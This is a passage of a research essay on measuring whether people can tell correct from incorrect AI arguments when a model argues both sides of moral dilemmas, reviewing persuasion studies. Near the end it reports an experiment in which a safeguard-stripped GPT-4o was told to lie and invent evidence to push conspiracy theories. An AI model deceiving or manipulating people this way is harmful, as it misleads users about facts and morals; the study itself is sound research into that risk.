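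| Approval rates | Excess approval | Approvals that are correct if raters favour the right side | Approvals that are correct if raters favour the wrong side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 74% | 54 points | 52% | 48% |
| 100% and 54% | 54 points | 65% | 35% |
| 80% and 20% | 0 points | 80% | 20% |
| 50% and 50% | 0 points | 50% | 50% |
| 30% and 28% | −42 points | 52% | 48% |

Excess approval and the ceiling measure different things, since raters who approve of very little can be as undiscriminating as raters who approve of nearly everything. But a large excess limits the ceiling, because no approval rate can go above 100%. With an average excess *E*, written as a fraction, the ceiling is at most 1/(1 + *E*), which is 65% for an excess of 54 points.

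The table also shows that when both sides win high and similar approval, a researcher learns fairly precisely that approval is about as good a guide as a coin flip. Rates of 80% for one side and 20% for the other look much better, but they are less informative, because approval could be right four times in five or wrong four times in five.

Many studies use a panel's majority verdict rather than individual ratings. Each approval rate then becomes 1 if most of the panel approved and 0 if not. Suppose a panel approves both sides on six dilemmas out of ten and one side on the other four. At most 10 of the 16 conclusions it approved can be correct, so the ceiling is 62.5%. On the six dilemmas where it approved both sides, exactly half of its approvals are correct, however large the panel.

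Researchers have used logic in place of an answer key before. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) checks models for sets of answers that cannot all be right, using questions whose correct answers are hard to verify. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, applies similar reasoning to models that grade other models. If two judges disagree about which tasks a third model completed correctly, they can't both be entirely right, and the pattern of disagreement limits how accurate they can be.

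These checks can expose bad judgement but can't confirm good judgement. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) warns that logical consistency cannot detect an unknown answer key, and that a test may not have one. Many errors can pass such checks. Zhang and Gondara (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, varied the wording and format of financial questions and found that 60% of models' wrong answers were highly consistent across the variants. In more than three quarters of those cases, the model gave the identical wrong answer every time. Raters who firmly reject every argument for withholding could be making the same sort of error, and the ceiling would still look excellent.

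### When the model is usually right

The coin toss makes the two sides equally likely to be correct, which suits a test of the raters. In ordinary use, though, the model gives the answer it favours, which may well be right more than half the time.

Bayes' rule handles this. Let *p* be the probability that the model's conclusion is correct before anyone rates it. The odds that it is correct are then *p*/(1 − *p*), and approval multiplies those odds by a likelihood ratio, which is the approval rate for correct conclusions divided by the approval rate for wrong ones:

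odds after approval = odds before approval × likelihood ratio

In the nurse's case the ratio is at most 80/74, or 1.08. Suppose the model is right on 70% of dilemmas where raters respond this way. The odds that it is right are 70 to 30, or 2.33, before approval. Approval raises the odds to at most 2.52, which is a probability of 72%. If raters slightly favour the wrong side, the ratio is 74/80 and approval lowers the probability to 68%.

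| How often the model is right | Range after approval, rates of 80% and 74% | Range after approval, rates of 80% and 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 48% to 52% | 20% to 80% |
| 70% | 68% to 72% | 37% to 90% |
| 90% | 89% to 91% | 69% to 97% |

So someone who takes approved advice from a model that is right 90% of the time will usually get good advice, but almost entirely because the model is usually right, whether or not its advice is approved. The same arithmetic applies to the known-answer item about a rare disease, where a positive result multiplies very low odds of illness by 20 and still leaves them low. *From blue November to broader diagnosis* illustrates the point for medical tests in general with 500,000 simulated result tables. How common a disease is affects how likely a positive result is to be correct, even though it does not change the test's error rates.

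For moral advice, *p* is hard to find. Researchers cannot estimate it from the ratings and then use it to defend those same ratings. If a model also argues better for its own answers, whether or not they are correct, as debates run by Carro and colleagues suggest it might, approval will be higher in ordinary use than in the test, and the ratio from the test may not carry over.

The closest published measure to this ratio is the "agent score difference", which Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) propose in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, a paper on how weaker judges can supervise stronger AI systems. It is the logarithm of the judge's probability for the true answer after a model has argued for it, minus the logarithm of the judge's probability for the false answer after a model has argued for that. If the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, the score is the logarithm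 of 0.8/0.6, or about 0.29. They point out that the two probabilities need not sum to 1, because each describes what the judge believes after hearing a different argument. One of the formats they tested, Propaganda, is much like a both-sides test because the judge sees a single argument for one side. They use it as a simplified model of training AI on human feedback. Their score requires an answer key. Without one, a researcher can calculate how far the score is from zero but not whether it is positive or negative.

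### Gaps that arise by chance

Small samples make raters look better at telling which side is correct than they are. If the true approval rate is 70% for both sides, approval doesn't indicate which side is correct. But with 20 raters per side, each observed rate has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 20), or about 10 points, and the difference between the two rates has a standard error of about 14.5 points. On average, the observed rates will differ in one direction or the other by about 0.8 times that standard error, or 12 points.

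The ceiling formula always puts the larger rate on top, so it counts these chance gaps as discrimination. Adding raters per dilemma helps, but adding dilemmas does not, because the same error occurs in each one.

| Raters per side | Average gap from chance alone | Apparent ceiling (true value 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 points | 54% |
| 50 | 7 points | 53% |
| 100 | 5 points | 52% |
| 200 | 4 points | 51% |

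The error makes the ratings look better than they are, so an uncorrected ceiling of 54% still counts against them. Excess approval doesn't have this bias because it is a plain sum in which errors above and below the true value cancel out over many dilemmas.

One correction is to split the sample. The researcher randomly divides each side's raters into two halves, uses the first half to decide which side is more popular, and calculates both approval rates from the second half. Swapping the halves and averaging the results uses all the data. If the two sides are equally popular, the one that scored higher by chance in the first half is no more likely than the other to score higher in the second, so the average gap falls to zero.

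Splitting overcorrects when the real gap is small, because the less popular side sometimes comes out ahead in the first half. With true rates of 80% and 74% and 20 raters per side, the real gap is 6 points, but the uncorrected gap averages about 12 and the split-sample gap under 2. It makes sense to report both versions of the ceiling, since the true value lies between their averages.

A multilevel model usually makes better use of the data. It estimates the effects of raters, dilemmas and sides together:

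*z*(probability of approval) = average leniency + rater's leniency + dilemma's overall appeal ± half the dilemma's gap

Here *z* converts a probability into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The sign is plus for one side and minus for the other. The model uses all the dilemmas to estimate how large real gaps tend to be, then shrinks each observed gap towards zero, more strongly when the gap is based on few raters. As a rough illustration in percentage points, suppose real gaps have a standard deviation of 10. An observed gap of 12 points shrinks to about 4 with 20 raters per side, and to between 8 and 9 with 100. The ceiling is then calculated from the model's estimates instead of the raw rates. Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2024), in *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, fitted a model of this type to 256,337 judgements of news headlines, with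 separate terms for participants, headlines and studies.

The terms for individual raters matter because one person usually judges many items, and a lenient person is lenient on all of them. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, simulated comparisons between AI models using real ratings, including a set in which 123 people had each judged the safety of the same 350 conversations. With 5,000 ratings, ignoring who had rated what made the evidence for a difference in accuracy look stronger than it was, giving a *p*-value of 0.019 instead of 0.045.

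Published advice conflicts on whether to use a fixed number of ratings to cover more items or to get more ratings per item. Pandita and colleagues consider the customary three to five ratings per item too few. On two of their three data sets, measures that used the full spread of opinion needed the fewest ratings in total, and worked best with 40 to 100 raters per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) also found that using fewer items with more responses each could make results more reproducible. But *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), which focused on ranking systems consistently, found that adding items helps more.

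For a both-sides test, the answer depends on which figure the researcher wants. Suppose the researcher has 2,000 ratings and true excess approval varies between dilemmas with a standard deviation of 20 points.

| Design | Standard error of average excess approval | Upward error in the ceiling when true rates are 70% and 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 dilemmas, 20 raters per side | 3.5 points | 4 points |
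| 10 dilemmas, 100 raters per side | 6.6 points | 2 points |

More dilemmas give a better estimate of average excess approval, and more raters per dilemma give a better ceiling. For each dilemma, 100 raters per side is a reasonable default. With the ten contested, ten consensus and ten known-answer items in the nurse specification, the two main groups would need 6,000 ratings, or 600 people judging ten items each. That is more than enough to detect an excess as large as 54 points. A researcher comparing two models whose excess differs by only a few points should use 30 or more contested dilemmas.

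Results for a single dilemma are still rough. With 100 raters per side, the nurse's excess approval of 54 points and the 6-point gap between the sides each have a margin of error of about 12 points. The excess is large enough to show clearly that raters were persuaded in both directions, but the gap is too small to show which side they favour. Detecting a 6-point gap reliably would take nearly 800 raters per side, which is hardly worth the expense when the ceiling is about 50% either way.

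### The same two rates in research on false news

Psychologists who study false news face a similar problem. Someone who believes every headline will believe all the true ones, so researchers must also measure belief in false news to judge how well people tell the two apart. In *The Psychology of Fake News*, Pennycook and Rand distinguish discernment, which is belief in true news minus belief in false news, from overall belief, which is the sum or average of the two. Something that raises belief in both equally makes people more credulous but no worse at telling true from false. In a both-sides test, excess approval corresponds to overall belief, and the gap between the two approval rates corresponds to discernment.

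Signal detection theory, which began in research on perception, gives a more exact version. Batailler, Brannon and colleagues, in *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*, start from the hit rate *H* (the share of true items that people accept) and the false-alarm rate *FA* (the share of false items they accept). They use the same *z* as the multilevel model:

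- ability to discriminate: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*FA*)
- response bias: *c* = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*FA*)] / 2

A negative *c* means that people accept too readily. *c* is zero when the hit and false-alarm rates sum to 100%, which is also when excess approval is zero. Swapping *H* and *FA* leaves *c* unchanged, so researchers can calculate it for the nurse's dilemma without knowing which answer is correct. It is −0.74, which is very lenient. The swap reverses the sign of *d′*, however, so they can determine only that *d′* is either 0.2 or −0.2. With rates of 80% and 20%, *c* would be 0 and *d′* either 1.7 or −1.7.

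Leniency lowers the share of approvals that are correct, even among raters with some real ability. In a coin-toss design, raters with a *d′* of 1 are correct in 69% of their approvals if they are neutral, 57% if they are lenient (a *c* of −1), and 82% if they are strict (a *c* of 1). A ceiling close to 50% can therefore come from raters who see no difference between the sides or from raters who see one but approve too easily.

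Youden's index, a related measure from medical statistics, is the share of sick people a test correctly identifies plus the share of healthy people it correctly clears, minus 1. *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values* explains that a score of 0 means the test is useless. Excess approval from forced verdicts is the same quantity if we treat a rater's verdict as a test for which argument the rater has read. A score of 54 points would be respectable for a medical test, but it is worrying for moral advice because we can often tell from people's moral verdicts which text a coin toss assigned them.

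Some both-sides tests will use a 1-to-7 agreement scale instead of a yes-or-no question, which makes comparing average scores risky. Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2023), in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, modelled three groups with identical ability to tell true news from false. The average scores for true and false items differed by 0.997 points when raters used the whole scale, by 1.184 when they were stricter, and by 2.180 when they mostly chose 1 or 7. The researchers recommend using the area under the ROC curve instead, which depends only on the order of the ratings. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true item gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. In their example it barely changed between the groups. In a both-sides test it would again have two possible values, such as 0.6 or 0.4, depending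 on which side is correct.

Real headline data look quite different from the nurse's 80% and 74%. Sultan and colleagues found that people accepted 68.5% of true headlines and 32.8% of false ones, an excess of only about 1 point. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, combined results from 194,438 people in 40 countries and found that people leaned towards scepticism: they were better at rating false news as false than true news as true. But headlines usually come without supporting arguments, whereas in a both-sides test a capable model argues for each conclusion. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), judges who heard a single advocate were right 51% of the time beforehand and 49% afterwards.

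A gap between the sides may also reflect raters' prior opinions. In *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025) distinguish the ability to tell true from false (discernment), a general readiness to accept claims, and "myside bias", a greater readiness to accept claims that fit one's views. Headline studies can balance items that favour one political side with items that favour the other. A single dilemma cannot be balanced this way, so a gap caused by prior opinions will look just like discernment. Known-answer items help only in part, since the same raters may judge questions of fact better than questions of ethics.

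## What happens when AI argues both sides of a moral question

No published experiment seems to include every part of a both-sides test, but several include enough to suggest how one would turn out. In most of them, people's verdicts moved towards whichever conclusion the AI defended. The results conflict on how much of this shift was due to the AI's reasons.

### Advice for and against pushing a stranger

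Three weeks after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl turned its inconsistent moral advice into something close to a both-sides test. *The moral authority of ChatGPT* (2023), an early version of *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, used six of the chatbot's answers on whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, three in favor and three against. Each participant read one answer, attributed to either ChatGPT or an unnamed moral adviser, and then judged one of two dilemmas. In the switch dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge dilemma, someone can stop the trolley only by pushing a large stranger off a bridge into its path.

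The footbridge results that Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) repeat in *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* show double approval. When ChatGPT advised pushing, 63% of participants said that pushing was right. When it advised against pushing, 25% said pushing was right, so 75% agreed with the advice. Excess approval is 63 + 75 − 100 = 38 points, and at most 75 of every 138 approvals (54%) can be for the correct conclusion. When the same texts seemed to come from a moral adviser, 72% agreed with the advice to push and 83% with the advice against it, an excess of 55 points. The difference between the two sources narrowly missed statistical significance.

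Eighty percent of participants said they would have made the same judgment without the advice. Those reports could be accurate even if the groups' judgments differed by as much as 40 points, because the remaining fifth of each group could have changed their minds to match the advice. Better evidence that participants underestimated the advice's influence is that the judgments they believed they would have made without it still differed significantly depending on which advice they had read. Asking people what they would have thought without an argument therefore can't replace a control group that reads none.

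The experiment had no such group. Most people oppose pushing the stranger, so the advice to push probably had most of the effect, but the results can't confirm this. Nobody assigned ChatGPT a side or matched the texts for length and detail, either.

A more serious problem is that the analysis excluded most participants. After giving their verdicts, participants had to identify who had advised them and what the advice was, and only 767 of 1,851 (41%) got both right. Someone who endorsed pushing after reading advice against it might later misremember the advice as favourable, and excluding such people would raise measured approval of both sides. If the advice had no effect on those who failed the checks, excess approval in the full sample would have been roughly 16 points instead of 38.

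Advice may also sway people more easily in the footbridge case than in most others. Krügel and colleagues used it again in their follow-up because advice had influenced people surprisingly strongly the first time. Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, ran two studies with 1,925 people in total and found that ChatGPT's advice influenced decisions about as much as an expert's did, but didn't influence every decision. Decisions based on negative emotions were harder to influence, and advice to take a small reward immediately had no effect. An AI can therefore argue both sides of a question but move people towards only one of them.

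### Taking the argument away

The follow-up tested whether people's verdicts changed because of ChatGPT's reasons. In May 2023, Krügel and colleagues took two of the earlier answers, one for pushing and one against, and made a second version of each that kept the recommendation word for word but left out the supporting sentences. Each of the 1,269 participants who passed the comprehension checks read one version and judged the footbridge case. The first two columns of figures show how many agreed with the advice they read. The ceiling is the largest share of approvals that can be correct.

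| Adviser and text | Agreed with advice to push | Agreed with advice not to push | Excess approval | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with argument | 70% | 73% | 43 points | 51% |
| ChatGPT, recommendation only | 77% | 77% | 54 points | 50% |
| Moral adviser, with argument | 75% | 82% | 57 points | 52% |
| Moral adviser, recommendation only | 78% | 81% | 59 points | 51% |

The arguments had no measurable benefit. ChatGPT's excess approval was 11 points lower with them than without them. Each percentage is based on roughly 160 people, so that difference has a margin of error of about 13 points and could easily be due to chance. The arguments may have added two or three points, but an increase of ten or more would be hard to reconcile with these results.

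Participants did find advice more plausible when it came with an argument. On a scale from 0 to 6, they rated the plausibility of ChatGPT's advice 3.95 on average with an argument and 3.29 without one. The moral adviser's ratings rose by about the same amount. Plausibility also depended on the source. Among people who followed reasoned advice, the same text scored 4.31 if it came from ChatGPT and 3.79 if it came from a moral adviser, although they considered ChatGPT the lesser moral authority.

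Krügel and colleagues suspect that people take advice because it relieves them of a hard choice, then look for a way to justify following it. On this account, people who follow a chatbot's advice credit its reasoning because the chatbot has little moral authority. The ratings fit this explanation, but the experiment did not test it directly.

"Persuasiveness" has so far referred only to arguments, but these results complicate that usage. If a text without an argument changes verdicts as much as one with an argument, the 43 points of excess approval for ChatGPT's full answers are poor evidence that it argued well. In the invented scores for the nurse's dilemma, the model's reasons accounted for most of the excess approval, but in the footbridge dilemma, bare recommendations could account for all of it. High approval may therefore reflect deference to an adviser rather than a correct answer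 or a good argument.

This conclusion rests on only two short texts from a 2022 chatbot, and current models can write much better arguments. But a newer experiment also supports it. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) compared AI recommendations backed by good reasons, absurd reasons or no reasons. Recommendations with good reasons were no more persuasive than those with none, though absurd reasons may have made them less persuasive. The researchers think people judge each response separately and defer to it if it seems good enough.

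Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, found the opposite in a Moscow laboratory. Participants heard what they believed was an AI answering 18 moral dilemmas in a synthetic voice, and gave their own answer after each one. In fact, a member of the research team was playing recordings. On 12 of the dilemmas, the supposed AI's answer went against generally accepted moral norms. Some participants heard only the answers, while others also heard a sentence or two of justification, such as an appeal to minimising harm. Those who heard the justifications conformed more, by 0.8 of a standard deviation.

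When the supposed AI gave reasons, it influenced people about as much as six actors who posed as fellow participants on a video call and all gave the same answer. But agreement with the actors was often insincere. In that group, 56% of the answers people gave aloud differed from the ones they entered privately, compared with under 3% in the two AI groups. This is a good reason to collect verdicts privately in a both-sides test.

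The unusual answers may explain why reasons mattered in Moscow. In interviews, several people who had heard only the answers blamed them on poor training, and a reason may stop an odd answer from looking like a malfunction. But this can't fully explain the result, because pushing the stranger is also an unpopular answer, and a bare recommendation was enough in that case. The supposed AI also took only one side of each dilemma, so nobody knows whether its reasons would have worked as well for the other side.

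### Arguing against people's first answers

In some experiments, the AI argues against whichever answer the participant gave first. Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, asked 56 younger adults (aged 19 to 28) and 74 older adults (65 to 83) in Japan to judge the switch and footbridge trolley cases. They then showed each person a GPT-4o argument for the opposite answer. Afterwards, 32% of participants reversed their verdict on the switch case and 37% did so on the footbridge case.

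These reversal rates convert directly into excess approval if we assume that an argument for what someone already believes leaves their verdict unchanged. Suppose a share *p* of people favour pushing at first. A share *r* of them reverse after an argument against pushing, and a share *s* of everyone else reverse after an argument for it. In a both-sides test:

1. Approval of pushing would be *p* + (1 − *p*)*s*.
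2. Approval of not pushing would be (1 − *p*) + *pr*.
3. The sum minus 1 is (1 − *p*)*s* + *pr*, which is the overall share of people who reverse.

Excess approval would therefore be about 32 points on the switch case and 37 on the footbridge case. ChatGPT's advice produced 38 points on the footbridge case in the first American experiment, but the similarity may be partly luck. Nobody judged the dilemmas twice without a counterargument in between, so some participants may have changed their answers anyway. An experimenter also reminded participants of their answer before showing them the case against it, which may have pressured them to change it. Because Tamura and colleagues do not report reversals separately for each side, we can't calculate a ceiling.

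Before seeing any argument, 27% of the Japanese participants judged pushing appropriate, close to the 25% of Americans who endorsed it after ChatGPT advised against it. If the Americans started from a similar figure, nearly all of ChatGPT's influence on them came from its advice to push.

Older adults reversed their judgments more often than younger ones (39% against 23% on the switch case, and 41% against 32% on the footbridge case), although the overall age difference was not statistically significant. On the footbridge case, the older adults who reversed had lower scores on nearly all the cognitive tests. Age is hard to separate from familiarity with language models, since 84% of the younger group had used one before, compared with 12% of the older group. People who found a dilemma difficult were more likely to reverse on both cases, while general trust in AI made no significant difference.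 A test that recruits only young, confident raters could therefore underestimate how often arguments change other users' minds.

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) also chose which side the AI argued based on each participant's first answer, but they used live conversations. Fifty-three people in Hong Kong rated how immoral eight acts were on a scale from 1 to 9, including a manager promoting a relative who performed badly. Participants then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot for five minutes each. The chatbot had secret instructions to argue for leniency if the participant had rated the act above 5, and for strictness if they had rated it below 5. For the other four acts, participants chatted with a neutral bot about topics such as whether they preferred dogs or cats.

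Among the 26 people who encountered both kinds of persuasion, average ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 when the chatbot argued for strictness and fell from 7.5 to 7.1 when it argued for leniency. Neither average crossed the midpoint, so a yes-or-no question about whether the act was wrong might have recorded far fewer changes.

Each person's first rating decided which way the chatbot argued, so it always pushed people towards the middle of the scale. Extreme ratings tend to drift that way on a second attempt anyway (regression to the mean). Teng's team checked for this by splitting the control ratings at the same midpoint, and found no significant drift over the five minutes. But nobody who started out strict heard an argument for being stricter. The experiment therefore shows that people can move in either direction from different starting points, but it doesn't show how two randomly chosen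 groups would differ after hearing opposite arguments about the same act.

Participants rated the persuading chatbot and the neutral one equally convincing. Teng and colleagues infer that people did not notice the attempt to influence them. This is weak evidence, because ratings of how convincing a chatbot is about nepotism are hardly comparable to ratings of how convincing one is about cats. Still, the result suggests that asking people how convincing a chatbot was may not reveal that it has just changed their moral judgements.

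### Whether the changes last

The changes persisted when 47 of the participants in Hong Kong rated the same acts again two weeks later. Among the 26 people who had experienced both kinds of persuasion, ratings now averaged 4.7 for acts where the chatbot had argued for strictness and 7.0 for acts where it had argued for leniency. The paper describes the effect as growing stronger, but neither average differed significantly from the average right after the conversation. High ratings in the control condition had also fallen by then, so regression to the mean may explain part of the lasting leniency.

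Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, avoided this problem by choosing the direction of the chatbot's argument at random. In their first study, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with a chatbot built on GPT-4o before judging it again, and two weeks after that they judged all 20 again without the chatbot. About half the participants talked to a chatbot that reasoned from moral rules, and the rest to a utilitarian one, which favoured whatever would produce the most well-being overall.

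The researchers measured each person's general leanings with a method called process dissociation. In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act would do enough good that a utilitarian would accept it, while moral rules forbid it. In the other ten, the act does too little good to justify the harm, so both outlooks reject it. The method turns the two rejection rates into two scores:

- utilitarian leaning: *U* = share rejected where both outlooks reject the act − share rejected where they conflict
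- rule-based leaning: *D* = share rejected where they conflict ÷ (1 − *U*)

Someone who rejects nine of the ten acts that both outlooks condemn, and six of the ten on which the outlooks disagree, has a *U* of 0.3 and a *D* of 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86. The researchers then standardised the scores to compare groups.

Right after the conversations, people who had talked with the rule-based chatbot had stronger rule-based leanings than people who had talked with the utilitarian one, by 0.90 standard deviations. Two weeks later the difference was 0.53. The utilitarian chatbot's group had stronger utilitarian leanings, by 0.98 standard deviations right after the conversations and 0.73 two weeks later. If the scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.90 means that a randomly chosen person from the rule-based chatbot's group would have a stronger rule-based leaning than a randomly chosen person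 from the other group about 74% of the time. At 0.53, that falls to 65%.

A second study, with 274 Americans, added a control group that judged the dilemmas without a chatbot. Compared with this group, people who had talked to the rule-based chatbot had stronger rule-based leanings (by 0.77 standard deviations) and weaker utilitarian ones (by 0.75). The utilitarian chatbot strengthened utilitarian leanings by 0.67 standard deviations and had no significant effect on rule-based ones. So each chatbot changed people's leanings from what they would have been without it, which the American footbridge experiments could not establish.

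Lyu and colleagues conclude that participants absorbed the chatbots' arguments instead of merely complying, but this conclusion may be too strong. The final round reused the 20 dilemmas that people had already discussed, so some may have repeated answers they remembered. The leaning scores also combine many dilemmas, so they don't show whether both sides of any one dilemma would have won majority approval, and participants did not rate the arguments.

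Neither two-week experiment gave people the opposing case during that time, and hearing it might undo much of the effect. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, found that a robot's advice shifted choices temporarily, but that people often moved back towards their first preferences after receiving alternative input.

### How people rate the opposing advice

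Landes and colleagues come closest to having people rate a model's arguments for both sides. Their first study used six everyday dilemmas in which a person's interests conflict with someone else's. In one, a man has promised to sell his laptop to his uncle for $200, then learns he could get $300 online. GPT-4o wrote a four-sentence argument for each option. Each of the 189 British participants read only selfish advice or only altruistic advice, and marked on a 100-point slider what the person should do.

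Selfish advice produced verdicts about 13 points more selfish than altruistic advice did, yet participants rated its quality at an average of only 39.2 out of 100, compared with 78.9 for the altruistic advice. Anyone who saw only these ratings might have concluded that people could recognise bad advice and were safe from it. Disagreement about the selfish advice may partly explain the mismatch. Its ratings varied much more, so some readers may have found it sensible while others found it offensive.

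In a second study, 490 people gave verdicts before and after reading the advice. Their answers moved by an average of 22.2 points after selfish advice and 14.8 after altruistic advice. Selfish advice had the worse ratings in the first study but changed answers more, perhaps because people who start out generous have further to move. These figures are probably higher than usual, because the researchers chose two dilemmas on which advice had already worked.

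That study also varied the chatbot's reputation. Half the participants first saw it give useless answers, such as recommending potted plants and interpretive dance to someone whose teammates weren't doing their share. These participants rated it far lower than the others did, but its later moral advice influenced them just as much. Ratings of an adviser therefore seem to be a poor guide to its influence too. People tend to trust an AI adviser less when its advice is utilitarian, according to the University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) reports that people in 12 countries adjusted their judgements towards AI advice despite trusting it less than human advice.

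People can also prefer an adviser without agreeing with it. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 write four replies to each of eight everyday dilemmas, arguing for each of two options from each of two competing values. After checking that readers could identify the option each reply recommended, they had 121 people compare three advisers and choose which one they would want to ask. The most popular adviser, with 40% of choices, argued from the value the person ranked higher but recommended the option that value seemed to oppose. An adviser that matched the person on both value and option got 31%. However, the researchers inferred each person's favoured option from a questionnaire about values and didn't ask for a verdict, so the study can't provide approval rates.

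The table shows which parts of a both-sides test the main persuasion experiments included.

| Experiment | Opposite sides assigned at random | Group without AI advice | Recommendation without reasons | Separate ratings for each side | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krügel and colleagues, 2022 data | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Krügel and colleagues, 2023 data | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
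| Landes and colleagues | Yes | No, but verdicts before and after | Yes | Yes, for advice quality | No |
| Tamura and colleagues | No, opposed to first answer | No | No | No | No |
| Teng and colleagues | No, based on first rating | Neutral chatbot | No | No | Two weeks |
| Lyu and colleagues | Yes | Yes, in second study | No | No | Two weeks |
| Venerina and colleagues | No, one side only | Yes | Yes | No | No |

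No published study seems to have asked ethicists to rate one model's arguments for both sides of the same dilemma. None seems to have measured all three of lay people's own verdicts, their opinion of each argument, and whether they thought each side's conclusion was correct. Landes and colleagues asked lay people how good the advice was, not whether its conclusion was correct. The closest thing to an expert panel was the group of academics and clergy in Terwiesch and Meincke's contest, who saw only one side.

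## What happens when one side is known to be false

In the footbridge experiments, most people who were advised to push the stranger accepted the advice, and so did most people who were advised not to, but nobody can say which group was right. Known-answer items, where one of the two conclusions is certainly false, avoid this problem because researchers can check whether people approve more of the argument for the true conclusion.

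In the rare disease question, someone who tests positive is still very unlikely to be ill. Suppose 45% of people answer correctly without help, 75% answer correctly after reading an argument for the right answer, and 70% answer incorrectly after reading an argument for the wrong answer. In a moral dilemma, approval rates of 75% and 70% would mean that either 52% or 48% of the approved conclusions are correct. Here we know it is 52%, because the 75% approval rate is for the true side.

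Comparison with the no-argument group shows how much of each side's approval came from its argument. The argument for the right answer added 30 points to its side, and the argument for the wrong answer added 15. The 15-point difference is the truth advantage, which measures how much more persuasive arguments for true conclusions are than arguments made with equal effort for false ones. The approval rates differ by only 5 points because the true side started out less popular. The gap in approval can also be larger than the truth advantage. If most people already know the answer, the true side will get far more approval even when both arguments are equally persuasive.

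### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments of this kind with 2,724 Americans. Participants described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They were then randomly assigned, with equal odds, to a chatbot that argued for the theory or one that argued against it. The analysis included only people whose initial belief was between 25 and 75, so they resembled raters facing a contested dilemma more than committed believers or sceptics.

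Conspiracy theories are less certain to be false than wrong answers in arithmetic, because participants chose their own theories and a few conspiracy theories turn out to be true. Costello and colleagues use conspiracy theories as a stand-in for claims with little evidence. Common topics included the Kennedy assassination, the September 11 attacks and COVID-19.

The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o that had been retrained to remove its safeguards, and its instructions allowed it to lie and invent evidence. Belief in a conspiracy theory rose by nearly 14 points on average when the chatbot argued for it and fell by about 12 when the chatbot argued against it. These effects did not differ significantly in size. The two groups ended up about 26 points apart, which is the persuasion effect on the belief scale. One participant's confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft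 to control people's behaviour went from 49% to 99%. The conversations also changed belief in conspiracy theories that the chatbot had not discussed.

OpenAI's safeguards made no measurable difference. In the second experiment, the standard version of GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points and lowered it by 12.9.

Participants preferred the arguments for the false side. In the first experiment, they rated the strength of arguments for the conspiracy theories at 4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 for arguments against them. They also found the chatbot more informative and more collaborative when it argued for a conspiracy theory, and their trust in AI rose more afterwards. The pattern was the same in the second experiment. Anyone using these ratings to decide which chatbot gave better answers would have picked the one that was misleading people. Participants may have preferred it partly because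 they had chosen theories they found somewhat credible, so a chatbot arguing against a theory had to contradict them.

Arguments against conspiracy theories produced large changes in belief more often than arguments for them, a difference hidden by the averages. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory lowered their belief in it by at least 40 points. Among people who heard the case for a theory, only about half that share raised their belief by as much. Arguments for conspiracies more often produced small changes, leaving people with the impression that the theory might have some truth to it. Costello and colleagues suggest that truth may have an advantage in producing large or lasting changes, but they found this pattern only after looking through the data, so it needs a separate test. Yes-or-no verdicts would miss the pattern because they count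 a move from 45 to 55 the same as a move from 45 to 95, so it is worth also asking raters in a both-sides test how confident they are.

False beliefs created this way were easy to correct, at least immediately. After the first experiment, the researchers told people who had heard the case for a conspiracy that the chatbot might have misled them, and a second chatbot rebutted the first one's false claims. Belief fell to about 6 points below its starting level. Some of that drop may reflect annoyance at being deceived, or a wish to give the answer the researchers now clearly wanted.

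### Allowing only accurate claims

In their third experiment, with 818 people, Costello and colleagues told the chatbot to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it argued. The case for conspiracies raised belief by 4.8 points, roughly two thirds less than in the first experiment and 60% less than in the second. The case against them lowered belief by 11.2 points, about as much as before. An automated fact-checker scored the accuracy of the chatbot's claims from 0 to 100. The false side's average rose from 77 in the second experiment to 90, almost level with the true side's 91.

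Much of this apparently large truth advantage arose because the chatbot stopped arguing for the false side. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a conspiracy theory, it did not do so properly, often starting out in support of the theory but arguing against it as it set out the facts. Those conversations lowered belief in the theory by an average of 14.4 points.

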